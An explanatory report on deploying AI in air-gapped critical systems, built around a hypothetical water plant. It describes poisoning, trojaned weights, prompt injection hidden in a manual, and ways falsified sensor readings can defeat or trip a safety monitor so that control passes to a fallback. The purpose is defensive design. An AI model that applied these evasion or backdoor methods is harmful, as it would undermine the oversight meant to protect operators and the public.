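# AI systems that must behave predictably under attack and run without external services

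## The three requirements and who imposes them

Most people use an AI model as an online service. Their program sends a question to a company's data centre, which sends back an answer. Some operators cannot work that way. A classified network has no open route to the internet, a weapons laboratory may not let its questions leave the building, and a power station or an aircraft has to keep working when its communication links fail. Operators like these set three requirements for an AI system.

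- Predictable behaviour under attack. The system stays within limits that the operator stated in advance, including while an adversary tries to push it out of them.
- No external dependencies. An external dependency is anything outside the operator's control that the system needs for starting, running, repair or updates. A supplier's server is one, and so is a licence check over the internet.
- Physically controlled and auditable hardware. The operator holds the machines, decides who may touch them, and can establish afterwards what they ran and who changed it.

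A system can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others. A server in a locked room with no network cable is under its owner's control and depends on nobody outside, but the model on it may still give a dangerous answer if someone adds a misleading page to the documents it reads. A supplier's model may be very well defended against attack, but customers lose access if the supplier withdraws it.

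### Weights, inference and where the model runs

A trained model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training produces and that developers store as files. Training takes large amounts of data and computing power, and happens once or at long intervals. Inference is the everyday use of the trained model, running it on an input to get an output. It normally doesn't change the weights, so an operator who has the files and a suitable computer can keep running the same model for years without any contact with its maker.

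With a hosted model, the supplier keeps the weights and runs inference on its own machines, and the customer's program sends inputs and receives outputs over a network. The supplier can see every input, replace the model overnight or refuse service. When the operator runs a model on site, the inputs stay in the building and the model changes only when the operator changes it. However, the operator must buy, defend and replace the hardware, and the model is often weaker than the best hosted one. Operators usually start with an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights so that anyone can run it.

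A hypothetical water treatment plant has cut its control network off from the outside and runs two models. A small model reads sensors for flow, pressure, chlorine and pump vibration, and flags abnormal readings. A language model uses the plant's manuals to answer operators' questions, such as how to restart a dosing pump after a power cut. Neither model moves a valve, but the small one can still do harm by failing to flag an abnormal reading, and the language model by giving an operator a wrong step.

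### What "predictable" means

Predictable behavior covers three properties. Repeatability means that the same input to the same model always gives the same output. Bounded output under attack means that the output stays in an acceptable range when someone alters the input by up to a stated amount. Bounded response time means that the answer arrives before a stated deadline, even in the worst case.

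Let f(x) be the model's output on input x. Repeatability requires f(x) to have a single value, regardless of when the model runs or how busy the machine is. Bounded output requires f(x′) to stay in an acceptable set for every altered input x′ within ε of x. Bounded response time requires that the response time T(x) never exceed a deadline D for any input the system accepts.

A system can meet some of these requirements without meeting the others. In its simplest form, the plant's sensor model is a rule that raises a flag when chlorine exceeds 4.0 milligrams per litre. Suppose the true level is 4.3, but an attacker who has reached the sensor wiring lowers the reading by 0.4. The rule receives 3.9 and raises no flag. It would return the same result within a millisecond every time, but it gives no protection against this attack.

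Suppose the plant replaces the rule with a model that adds random noise to many copies of the reading and takes a vote among the results. The share of votes for "abnormal" might be 93% on one run and 91% on the next, so the score is not repeatable. But when a reading is far from the threshold, the vote is so lopsided that a small change to the input cannot change the outcome, so the decision is still bounded.

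A language model can respond too late even if it always gives the same answer to the same question and can only quote approved passages from the manuals. If it produces 20 tokens (word fragments) a second, a 40-token answer takes 2 seconds. Someone who gets it to recite a 4,000-token procedure ties it up for 200 seconds, while an operator waits with an alarm sounding. A contract that requires only "predictable" behavior doesn't specify which of these failures the supplier must prevent.

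### Degrees of isolation

Isolation comes in several strengths, and each leaves something for the operator to guard.

| Arrangement | What crosses the boundary | What still needs guarding |
|---|---|---|
| Private network | Traffic between the operator's own sites, behind firewalls | Every firewall rule and every remote-maintenance account |
| One-way link | Data in one direction, through hardware that has only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other | Whatever travels in the permitted direction |
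| Full air gap | Nothing by network; people carry data across in a deliberate, controlled transfer | The drives, the laptops and the people who carry them |
| Field equipment that loses its connection | Everything while the link holds, nothing when it fails | Behaviour at the moment of loss, and data that has since gone stale |

The direction of a one-way link determines what it protects. A water plant would point it outwards, so that head office can see the readings but nobody can send a command back. A classified network that needs outside data would point it inwards, so that it can receive files without letting secrets out.

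An air gap is less absolute than its name suggests. Nguyen (2026), in *Air-Gapped*, a sponsored paper from the security training organisation SANS, describes a shift from treating isolation as a fixed condition to treating it as an objective that controls have to achieve. The older view fails in ordinary situations. A plant that lets a contractor plug in a laptop once a month, for example, is not isolated while the laptop is connected.

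Field equipment becomes isolated whether or not anyone planned for it. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington research centre CSIS, reports that most drones in use today need a continuous link to a human operator to fly, navigate and identify targets. When jamming, terrain or distance cuts the link, most of them crash or drift off course. These drones therefore rely on an external connection that the enemy can cut.

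*Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026) recommends air-gapped models, which run on networks with no outside connection, for national defence, research laboratories and critical infrastructure. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, published the paper in February 2026 with sponsorship from the Department of the Air Force's AI Accelerator. Viggh and Tsagaratos object to cloud models because the provider can see all its clients' queries, training data may leak, and hostile text may draw out sensitive information. They also warn that hidden biases in a model may affect reports and executive decisions, and that data-protection law makes it risky to hand decision support to foreign companies. They cite Samsung, whose proprietary source code leaked through ChatGPT.

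The argument is strong on confidentiality and independence. If Samsung's staff had given their code to a model on the company's own servers, no outside firm would have received it, although a well-run private network would have been enough for that. The air gap helps less with the other points. Bias is in the model's weights, so it comes in with the files. Prompt injection is text placed in material a language model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. It also works on a machine with no network connection if somebody brings in a document containing it. The gap does remove the attacker's easiest route for getting stolen data out.

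### Four openings for an attacker

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a public taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, currently *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025). It separates predictive systems, such as the plant's sensor model, from generative ones, such as its language model. Within each group, it classifies attacks by the stage of the system's life and by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. The attacker's goal may be to make the system unavailable, corrupt its outputs or extract private information. For generative systems, NIST adds misuse, in which the attacker bypasses the developer's safeguards. An operator deciding where to place defences may find it easier to sort the same attacks by point of entry.

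An attack can begin as early as the training data. An attacker who controls part of that data can teach the model a mistake, which NIST calls poisoning. Suppose the water plant trains its sensor model on two years of archived readings, and an intruder has edited the archive so that one pattern of pump vibration is always labeled "normal". The model passes every test that the engineers draw from the same archive, but raises no alarm when the pump starts to fail in that way. The language model is also vulnerable, because its developer trained it on internet text that the plant never saw, and NIST counts such text among the data that attackers can manipulate.

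Few operators train a language model themselves, so the delivered files give attackers a second way in. Between the developer and the plant, someone can swap the weights or alter the software that loads them. NIST lists these as supply-chain attacks and warns that attackers can insert hidden "trojan" functions into the components of AI systems. A model with tampered weights might answer every question correctly except those about one chlorine valve. The air gap does not stop this, because the plant's own staff carry the file across it.

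Attackers can also manipulate the inputs a model receives during use. Against a predictive model this is called evasion, and the lowered chlorine reading was an example. NIST cites altered images that made vision systems mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs and made autonomous vehicles swerve into the opposite lane. Against a language model the equivalent is prompt injection, such as a line in a pump supplier's manual instructing the model to leave out a safety step. Attackers can also use inputs to disrupt timing, as in the taxonomy's "energy-latency" attacks, which make the model waste power and time.

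Finally, an attacker can target the machine itself. Someone with a key to the server cabinet can replace a disk, connect to a maintenance port or change the stored alarm threshold without knowing anything about machine learning. NIST leaves attacks on the underlying platform to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies, so an operator who works only through its machine-learning list will consider poisoned data but overlook physical access to the server.

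Defences against the attacks on the model are less well founded than most computer security. Cryptographers can prove some algorithms secure under stated conditions. NIST reports that no such proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms, and researchers have begun to prove limits on what popular defences can achieve. Engineers adopt most of these defences because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them. An operator therefore cannot rely on a large model alone to behave predictably under attack. The limits on its behaviour have to come largely from other components, such as a separate one that checks the model's outputs and a simpler system that can take over. Small models are a partial exception, since for some of them engineers can obtain a certified bound, which is a proof, or a statistical guarantee at a stated confidence, that no input change below a given size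 alters the result.

### Who imposes the requirements

The broadest recent text in US national security is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. It requires agencies to ensure, by contract "or other means", that no company or adversary has the capability to "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" a mission AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This comes close to a ban on external dependencies, but the mention of contracts weakens it, because a supplier that hosts a model can still switch it off, even if doing so breaches the contract. If "capability" is read literally, the government has to hold the weights itself.

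The memorandum came three months after a dispute about this kind of power. The Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic in February and March 2026, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic had rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance.

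The White House also defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions, robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones, and controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. This definition of robustness is broader than the one engineers usually use, which is that the output stays acceptable when someone alters the input to cause an error. The White House does not mention repeatability or response time by name, and none of its definitions includes a number, so each project has to set its own numbers.

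Projects on classified networks face such demands through accreditation. A designated official must review the evidence on the system's security and accept the remaining risk in writing before the system may operate. A significant change, which may include a new model, can reopen the decision. NSPM-11 also set deadlines of 90 days for a policy on AI in national security systems and 120 days for standard methods of testing them.

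The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) sets the requirements for weapons. It counts a weapon as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, the weapon can choose its targets and engage them with no more human input. It requires predictability under attack, with testing that gives sufficient confidence that the weapon works as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The weapon must also complete an engagement within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or obtain further input from the operator.

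The requirement for controlled hardware includes anti-tamper mechanisms and a rule that the weapon's technology and data sources must be transparent to the relevant staff, who must be able to audit and explain them. Independence from outside services is implied by the definition of failure, rather than required in a separate clause. The listed causes of failure include degraded communications, jamming, spoofing, enemy cyberattack and infiltration of the industrial supply chain. The department requires the weapon to do its job while keeping unintended engagements to an acceptable level, rather than the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never engaging anything.

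The Department of Defense requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and three to approve it again before fielding, unless it falls into an exempt class, such as operator-supervised defences of a base against incoming attacks. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, or to the countermeasures the department expects from an enemy, needs fresh approval. The department also wants proof that engineers can rapidly reprogram the weapon on new data. The two demands conflict because every reprogramming casts doubt on earlier test results and requires more testing.

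NSPM-11 ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and reviewed every year after that. No updated text appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 wording is still the one to design against. Analysts disagree about how much should change. CSIS would extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to software that picks targets and directs other weapons, while Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the present definitions. The department has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through review, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so outsiders cannot easily judge how strictly it applies the directive. The directive covers only weapons, so it does not apply to a language model that answers mechanics'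 questions on an air base.

Civil regulators mostly regulate AI through rules they wrote for computers and machinery in general. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires power plants to provide "high assurance" that their safety and security computers are protected against cyberattack, up to the strength of a reference attacker the Commission defines. The Federal Aviation Administration requires catastrophic failures in large passenger aircraft to be "extremely improbable", which its guidance defines as about one in a billion per flight hour.

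Testing alone cannot establish a failure rate that low. After n hours without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below roughly 3/n per hour. Showing a rate below one in a billion would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or a thousand aircraft flying continuously for about 340 years. A designer who wants to use a learned component therefore has to keep it away from functions whose failure would be catastrophic, or back it up with an independent system.

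Water utilities have more advice than rules on this subject. US and allied cyber agencies have issued joint, non-binding guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers and controllers that run equipment such as pumps, turbines and valves. The owner of the invented plant would have to write the limits for both models itself.

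## Deciding what the AI may control and what takes over when it fails

The first design decision is how much authority to give the AI. A model that only informs people can do harm only if somebody believes it. If the model acts on equipment, it can do harm before anybody has looked at its output, so its operator needs much stronger evidence that it is safe.

Neither model at the water plant moves a valve. Suppose the manager wants a third model to set the speed of the chlorine dosing pump, because a model that predicts changes in the river water could use less chlorine. The plant has to decide whether to allow this, what would catch a bad command, and what would run the pump afterwards.

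### Usage levels and technology classes

Functional safety is the engineering discipline of building protective systems for machinery. Its central idea is the safety function, which brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazard arises. For example, a safety function can automatically shut off a chlorine pump that is overdosing. The main standard, IEC 61508, sets requirements for software that engineers write to a specification, but a learned model gets its behaviour from data. Some safety standards forbid AI outright.

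The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical report on this problem, TR 5469, in 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report gives an example classification scheme with two axes. One axis, the usage level, describes the AI's position relative to the safety function.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the water plant |
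|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety-related system, which can act on its decisions automatically | A model decides when to cut off the chlorine pump |
| A2 | Works inside the safety-related system but cannot make its decisions | A model checks whether the cut-off's sensor is wearing out |
| B1 | Helps only during development, on a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool drafts the logic of the cut-off |
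| B2 | Helps only during development, on a function that cannot decide automatically | An AI tool drafts a diagnostic that only reports faults |
| C | Has no part in the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A model sets the pump speed, and its mistakes make the cut-off act more often |
| D | Has no part in the safety function and, because of separation and control, no effect on it | A model on a separate computer forecasts how much chlorine to buy |

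The technology class describes how far existing methods can assure the AI. In Class I, engineers can develop and review it entirely under existing functional-safety standards. In Class II, those standards cover only part of the work, but engineers can identify extra methods for the rest. Class III is for technology that nobody yet knows how to assure to the necessary level. One product can contain components of different classes. The C++ libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

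According to TR 5469, a Class I component can use existing methods at every level, and a Class II component needs additional requirements at levels A1 to C. No adequate set of methods is known for Class III components at those levels. All three classes are allowed at level D, because engineers only have to show by conventional methods that the AI cannot affect the safety function. Level D is also the only level at which the model may keep learning during operation.

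The scheme gives designers a strong reason to aim for level D. The proposed dosing model would be at level C, where there may be no accepted way to get a large neural network approved. A small network is more likely to be approved if engineers can obtain a certified bound for it.

A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this guidance into requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, the notice for part 1 from the German standards body DIN, describes requirements for use alongside the existing functional-safety standards. The British standards body BSI lists the effect of security threats on safety within the scope. Part 3, a set of examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project record for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. No later stage appears to have followed by early December. Because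 TS 22440 is unfinished, a project that starts now has to work from TR 5469, which sets no pass criteria, and agree those with its own assessor.

### A hydrogen-leak predictor at level D

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, October 2026) gives an example of a level D claim. It presents the design of an AI system for bunkering, the transfer of compressed hydrogen fuel from the shore to a ship. Hydrogen is colourless and odourless, and it burns in air at concentrations between 4% and 75%. If a leak in an enclosed space reaches 4%, a conventional emergency shutdown closes the valves and stops the pumps.

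Existing sensors show only the present concentration, and a detailed physical simulation takes hours. The AI system produces a forecast in seconds. A group of small neural networks first estimates the leak rate from early sensor readings. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives a range of uncertainty with each prediction, then forecasts how the gas will spread. Operators in the control room see a map of predicted concentrations with confidence bounds, and can act before the shutdown is triggered.

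In tests, the average error was 0.052 grams per second for the leak rate and about 0.018 for the concentration; the sensor's precision was ±0.01. The data came from hydrogen releases in an open-ended rectangular channel, because the team knew of no public dataset for the ship compartment where such a leak would collect. The results support the method, but a shipowner would need new tests before relying on it.

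Flehmig and colleagues assign the AI to level D because a separate conventional controller runs the shutdown. If the forecast is wrong or the AI computer crashes, the valves still close at the flammability limit. The design also checks the format and range of incoming data, monitors for inputs unlike the training data, and lets a person override the output, but the shutdown does not depend on any of these additions.

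The separation is convincing, but the level is open to dispute. The predictor is meant to help operators avoid emergency shutdowns, so it changes how often the safety function has to act. TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers this demand rate. Suppose a shutdown system fails once in 1,000 demands. With one serious leak a year, the expected interval between failures is 1,000 years. If reassuring forecasts lead operators to keep pumping through small leaks, and demands rise to five a year, the interval falls to 200 years, even though the shutdown system is unchanged. An assessor should therefore ask for evidence of how operators behave when they can see the forecast, as well as for the wiring diagram.

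### What nine cyber agencies advise

The non-binding guidance available to water utilities is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which nine agencies in seven countries issued on 3 December 2025. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with co-authors that include the US National Security Agency and the British, German and Australian cyber authorities.

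The agencies match types of AI to the levels of the Purdue model, a widely used way of numbering the layers of an industrial network. Sensors, pumps and valves are at level 0, and the controllers that run them are at level 1. Level 2 holds the control-room systems for a single process, level 3 the site-wide systems such as the archive of readings, and levels 4 and 5 the business networks. Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3. Some modern controllers at level 1 run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies or help hold a known safe state, while models at level 3 predict which machines will need maintenance. Language models typically belong at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant.

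CISA and its partners say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. The water plant's manual assistant comes close to making such decisions. Looking up a pump seal's part number is harmless, but a procedure for restarting a chlorine pump affects safety if the operator follows it without checking. The plant could keep the assistant on the business network and have it show the original manual page beside every answer.

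The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices them. Where a model does change control logic, they suggest adding points where a person must intervene, triggered by a safety threshold, a different sensor or a change in the plant's state. Human approval suits slow decisions, such as whether to take a generator out of service next week. It works much less well for a pump whose speed changes every minute, because an operator who has to approve hundreds of small changes in a shift will soon approve them without looking.

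Human supervision can also introduce errors. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who doesn't know there is black ice on the road, cannot see why the automatic system is driving so cautiously, and takes over. The driver makes things worse because the system had better information. A design that relies on human approval should therefore specify what the person will see, how long they will have to decide, and which independent reading they can check.

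The agencies also want operators to control AI built into other products. Some industrial devices now contain AI features that may need an internet connection, which makes them an external dependency. The guidance recommends contracts in which the vendor lists the AI features, accepts conditions under which the operator can disable them, and explains whether the product can run on site without a continuous connection to the vendor's cloud. Before buying, the water plant should check the vendor's claims by disabling the AI feature and unplugging the network cable to see whether the pump controller still works.

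Finally, operators should set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, such as a minimum level of performance or safety. The agencies give no figures. Their fictional example, a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, has a target of 25% less downtime but no error rate at which the owner should switch the model off. The water plant might return the pump to conventional control after three interventions by the safety equipment in a week, or two wrong answers in a monthly set of 50 test cases, and keep it there until an engineer has found the cause. Operators can apply such rules only if they keep monitoring the system after acceptance.

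### How an untrusted model can run a process

The Simplex architecture, a design from the 1990s, lets a component that nobody can verify control a dangerous process. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, a 2008 position paper by Sha, explains the idea with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program sorts correctly but cannot prove it for a fast one. They set a timer and let the fast program rearrange the items in a list, but not add, delete or alter them. If it finishes in time and a quick check confirms that the list is in order, they use its result. Otherwise they use the slow program, so the final result is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

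Physical processes need a different check, because a single pump setting cannot be judged "correct" on its own. The monitor accepts a command if the simple controller could still recover from the resulting state, and otherwise rejects it. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a working example. Its normal flight controller is complex and highly optimised, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

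ASTM's standard F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), applies the idea to uncrewed aircraft. For the chlorine pump, it would work as follows.

1. An input manager collects the readings, discards impossible values, and checks whether the rest agree with one another.
2. The AI proposes a pump speed.
3. A safety monitor compares the state of the water, the AI's proposal or both with a trigger threshold. The threshold lies inside the outer bounds that the process must never cross.
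4. While the threshold holds, a switch passes the AI's command to the pump. Once the process crosses it, the switch passes on the command of a recovery function, here a simple controller that sets the dose in proportion to the water flow.
5. When conditions have returned to normal, the monitor may give control back to the AI.

Everything in this list except the AI needs proper assurance. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and other engineers who revised the standard, explains that the monitor, switch and recovery function must meet the same assurance level as the job the AI is doing. If a failure in that job could be catastrophic, these components need the strictest level. This approach saves work because the components are small and the AI can be upgraded later with little recertification.

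The protection also covers only the operating conditions in which some monitor can detect misbehaviour and some recovery function can keep the process safe. If the flow-proportional controller works between 50 and 200 cubic metres an hour, and the monitor's sensor is reliable only above 80, the AI may run the pump only between 80 and 200. ASTM requires designers to calculate the protected range and keep the system inside it.

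The fallback can be much less capable than the AI. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for testing such systems, requires only that it be simple, verified and able to maintain or restore safety. But a weak fallback restricts what the AI can do. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) points out that the AI can operate only within the region from which engineers can certify that the backup controller will recover. Its method widens that region by switching between several backup controllers as conditions change. A water plant may gain more efficiency from a better fallback than from a better model, because a better fallback lets the model use more of the range it already handles well.

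For a simple machine, engineers can find the boundary by calculating the set of states from which the fallback always returns the machine to balance. They can also compute, during operation, every state the machine could reach in the next few moments, though this may need more computing power than a small controller has. When the equations are too complicated, they set limits by hand on quantities such as speed and distance.

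Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, used the first method on a motor-driven inverted pendulum and set limits by hand for a small wheeled rover. They ran the neural network under Linux in one isolated compartment of a chip, and put the sensors, motor control, monitor and safe controller in another. An intruder who took over the Linux side would still not control the motors directly. Because the network's outputs can arrive late, the monitor also switches to the safe controller when the network misses a deadline. In both experiments, the safe controller prevented failures that the network would have caused.

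Nuclear regulators have restricted the AI's role more than aviation has. *GURU* (2026), a design for automating engineering work with several AI agents, cites an assessment in which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects physics-based models in safety-significant roles. The design therefore treats validated physical calculations as the trusted component and uses a set of rules to determine whether an agent's proposal may proceed.

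This approach doesn't carry over easily to language models. A monitor can compare a chlorine level with a numerical limit, but there is no similar limit for a paragraph of advice. The plant can still put the monitor on the pump, where it will stop an overdose whether the command came from the dosing model or from an operator who followed a bad answer. In ASTM's own example, the ground-collision system on US Air Force F-16s, the pilot is the unassured component, and an autopilot takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

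### Timing the takeover

In the simplest case, a takeover protects the process only if detection and switching together take less time than the process needs to reach an unsafe level. Suppose the plant normally keeps chlorine at 2.0 milligrams per litre and must never exceed 4.0. If the pump sticks at full speed, the level rises by 0.01 every second. The engineers set the monitor's threshold at 3.0, which leaves 100 seconds before the level reaches 4.0.

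The chlorine analyser takes a sample every 30 seconds, and the result reaches the monitor 15 seconds later. To avoid reacting to a single bad reading, the monitor waits for two high readings in a row. In the worst case, the level passes 3.0 just after a sample. The next two samples come 30 and 60 seconds later, and the monitor has the second result after 75 seconds. Switching takes another 5 seconds, for a total of 80, so the design appears to pass with 20 seconds to spare.

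It fails because the pump needs time to slow down and overdosed water is already in the pipe. If the chlorine level keeps rising at the same rate for 30 seconds after the switch, it rises for 110 seconds in total and peaks at 3.0 + 0.01 × 110 = 4.1. To prevent this mistake, ASTM requires designers to count every delay, from the sensor input to the end of the recovery.

The threshold can be no higher than L − rT, where L is the outer limit, r is the worst-case rate of rise and T is the total delay. Here that is 4.0 − 1.1 = 2.9. A threshold of 2.8 gives a peak of 3.9. Acting on the first high reading would save 30 seconds and allow a threshold of 3.2, but then every faulty sample would trigger a switch to the fallback.

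The calculation must also use the fastest possible rate of rise. At night, when less water flows through the plant, the same pump might raise the level twice as fast. The highest permissible threshold would then be 4.0 − 2.2 = 1.8, below the normal level of 2.0, and the AI could never run the pump. Halving the pump's maximum output with a mechanical stop brings the rate back to 0.01 and the threshold back to 2.9, which better software cannot do. Where the equipment allows it, a physical limit on what the AI can command is often the cheapest safety measure, and an attacker on the network cannot remove it.

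### Stopping or continuing in a reduced mode

Stopping is the simplest fallback, and it suits equipment that is safe at rest. In the hydrogen transfer, closing the valves removes the source of the leak, and the only losses are time and money. A rover can brake, and a cargo drone over empty country can end its flight. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German design in which a drone that crosses its permitted boundary comes down before it can reach a populated area.

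Systems that cannot safely stop need a fallback that keeps working with fewer functions. ASTM calls this kind of recovery "fail functional", as distinct from "fail safe". An aircraft with passengers cannot stop in mid-air, and an inverted pendulum falls over if its motor stops. A nuclear reactor can shut down its chain reaction, but its fuel keeps producing heat, so cooling must continue.

If the chlorine pump stops while water keeps flowing, the plant sends out water without enough disinfectant. The engineers could stop the water as well, but then the town has only what is in the storage tanks, which might last six hours. They therefore need a reduced mode, in which the flow-proportional controller keeps the dose roughly right but uses somewhat more chlorine than the AI would. If this controller fails too, the second fallback is to stop everything.

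A reduced mode takes more work to verify than an off switch, and it can fail in ways that an off switch cannot. It also has to keep working for as long as it is needed, which for an aircraft means until landing but for a water plant cut off from its suppliers might mean months. The specification should state how long the plant can run in reduced mode and what it will lose. Without that information, an operator may hesitate to disable a misbehaving AI.

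### Falsified sensors, lost practice and forced fallbacks

A monitor is only as reliable as its sensors. If an attacker lowers every chlorine reading by 0.4, as in the earlier example, the monitor receives a reading of 2.8 when the true level is 3.2, and after the usual 110 seconds the water peaks at 4.3. If the attacker instead replays yesterday's normal readings, the monitor never reacts. A fallback that uses the same sensor to adjust the dose would make the problem worse by continuing to add chlorine to correct a shortage that doesn't exist.

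A second copy of the same equipment offers little protection. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a design for autonomous vehicles, notes that duplicates remain vulnerable to shared faults, and that using different algorithms or kinds of sensor reduces them. *GURU* reports the same concern from nuclear plants, where a software fault is present in every identical copy. The water plant can check its chlorine sensor against a dose calculated from the pump speed and water flow. If the pump feeds 500 grams of chlorine an hour into 100 cubic metres of water an hour, the dose is 5 milligrams per litre. Impurities may use up 0.5 milligrams per litre, so a reading of 2.0 milligrams per litre cannot be right. To hide an overdose, the attacker would also have to falsify the pump speed or water flow to match the false chlorine reading.

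The hydrogen design has this weakness because the predictor and the emergency shutdown can take their input from the same sensors, so a falsified reading could mislead both. The predictor adds no new danger here if it can't write to the sensor line, since the shutdown already depended on those sensors. But operators shouldn't treat a forecast of normal conditions as independent confirmation that the sensor readings are correct.

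Fallbacks that rely on people weaken as the AI improves, because staff get less practice. CISA and its partners warn that staff may lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails, though they don't measure how fast this happens. If the AI runs the pump 99% of the time, conventional or manual operation accounts for about 88 hours a year. That is less than 18 hours for each of five shift crews, or under two hours each if the AI runs the pump 99.9% of the time. The agencies recommend written procedures, and training in how to check the AI against other evidence, including vibration, temperature and the operators' own senses.

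The plant could also run the pump by hand for one full shift a month, with the AI disconnected. This would show whether the written procedure still matches the equipment and how long a takeover takes. If the crew needs three minutes to take over and an overdose becomes dangerous in under two, an automatic controller has to act first. That controller needs regular testing too, because a backup that nobody has used for a year may have failed without anyone noticing.

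An attacker may also want the fallback to take over. Adding 0.8 to a normal reading of 2.0 brings it to 2.8, which removes the AI from control without defeating the model. If the fallback is a complete stop, the attacker can use the safety monitor to shut down the plant. For the related problem of accidental triggers, ASTM advises designers to set an acceptable false-alarm rate and to prevent "chattering", the rapid switching between the AI and the fallback. Nesti and colleagues warn that such switching can itself make a machine unstable, so an attacker who can push a reading back and forth across the threshold might do more damage than one who holds it past the threshold.

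The usual remedy for chattering is to make it harder for the AI to regain control than to lose it. The plant might require 30 minutes of normal readings before the AI resumes control, and an engineer's inspection after the third switch in a day. An attacker can then keep the AI out of use for as long as the intrusion lasts. That is tolerable at a water plant with a sound reduced mode, but not for a weapon, which the Department of Defense expects to work against an enemy who is trying to stop it.

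Protecting against one of these attacks makes the other easier. To tolerate readings that are 0.4 too low, the engineers have to reduce the threshold from 2.8 to 2.4, so that the monitor still reacts when the true level reaches 2.8. But an attacker who can shift the readings by 0.4 in either direction can then trigger the fallback at will by raising a normal reading of 2.0 to 2.4. Independent sensors reduce this conflict because they make it harder to falsify readings in either direction. Without them, the engineers should choose the lower threshold only if the plant can tolerate the fallback for as long as an attacker keeps it there.

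## Finding and removing dependence on outside services and suppliers

A fallback protects the water plant when its AI crashes or gives a bad command, but not if the fallback, or the computer that runs its monitor, needs something only an outsider can supply. The plant's engineers therefore have to list every external dependency, replace what they can, and check the result by cutting the outside connection.

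### Building the inventory

Suppliers can say what their own products connect to, but their answers are often incomplete because most products contain other companies' software. Network traffic is better evidence. Engineers can log every request to the name server, which turns the names of outside services into network addresses, and add every outside name to the list of dependencies. The log should cover a full restart and the end of a month, because some programs contact their maker only when they start or on a fixed date.

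For each dependency, the engineers write down who controls it, what could replace it on site, how they would notice its loss, and how long the system would keep working without it. The system can run alone only for the shortest of these times, T = min(t₁, …, tₙ).

Suppose the plant finds a licence with a 30-day grace period, a disk that would fill up after 83 days, clocks that would drift too far apart after 87 days, and certificates that expire after 200 days. It can run alone for 30 days. An offline licence raises that to 83 days, and fixing the disk raises it to 87. Longer-lasting certificates would make no difference until the engineers had fixed the other three problems.

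### What the system needs to start and run

| Dependency | Replacement on site | How its absence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Model interface, through which a program sends questions to a supplier's server | A model server that accepts the same requests | Errors at once, or long waits while the program retries |
| Licence check | A licence file that works offline, or a local licence server | Nothing until the grace period ends, then a refusal to start |
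| Time server | A clock that all the machines follow | Nothing for weeks or months, then failed logins and log entries in the wrong order |
| Name server | A local name server or a fixed list of addresses | Slow starts, and errors that look like faults in other programs |
| Certificates, the signed files with which machines prove their identity | A local issuing authority and a calendar of expiry dates | Nothing until the expiry date, then machines refuse each other's connections |
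| Telemetry, the usage and fault reports that software sends to its maker | A local collector, or none | Usually nothing, unless unsent reports fill a disk |
| Hosted safety filter, which checks a model's inputs or answers | A local filter with its own tests | The program refuses every question, or passes on unchecked answers |

Dependencies are hardest to catch when they cause failures long after the connection to the outside service is lost. If a program writes 50 megabytes of telemetry an hour and can't deliver it, the backlog grows by 1.2 gigabytes a day and fills 100 gigabytes of free space in 83 days. The model then stops because the server can't write to its disk, and the error message may not mention telemetry.

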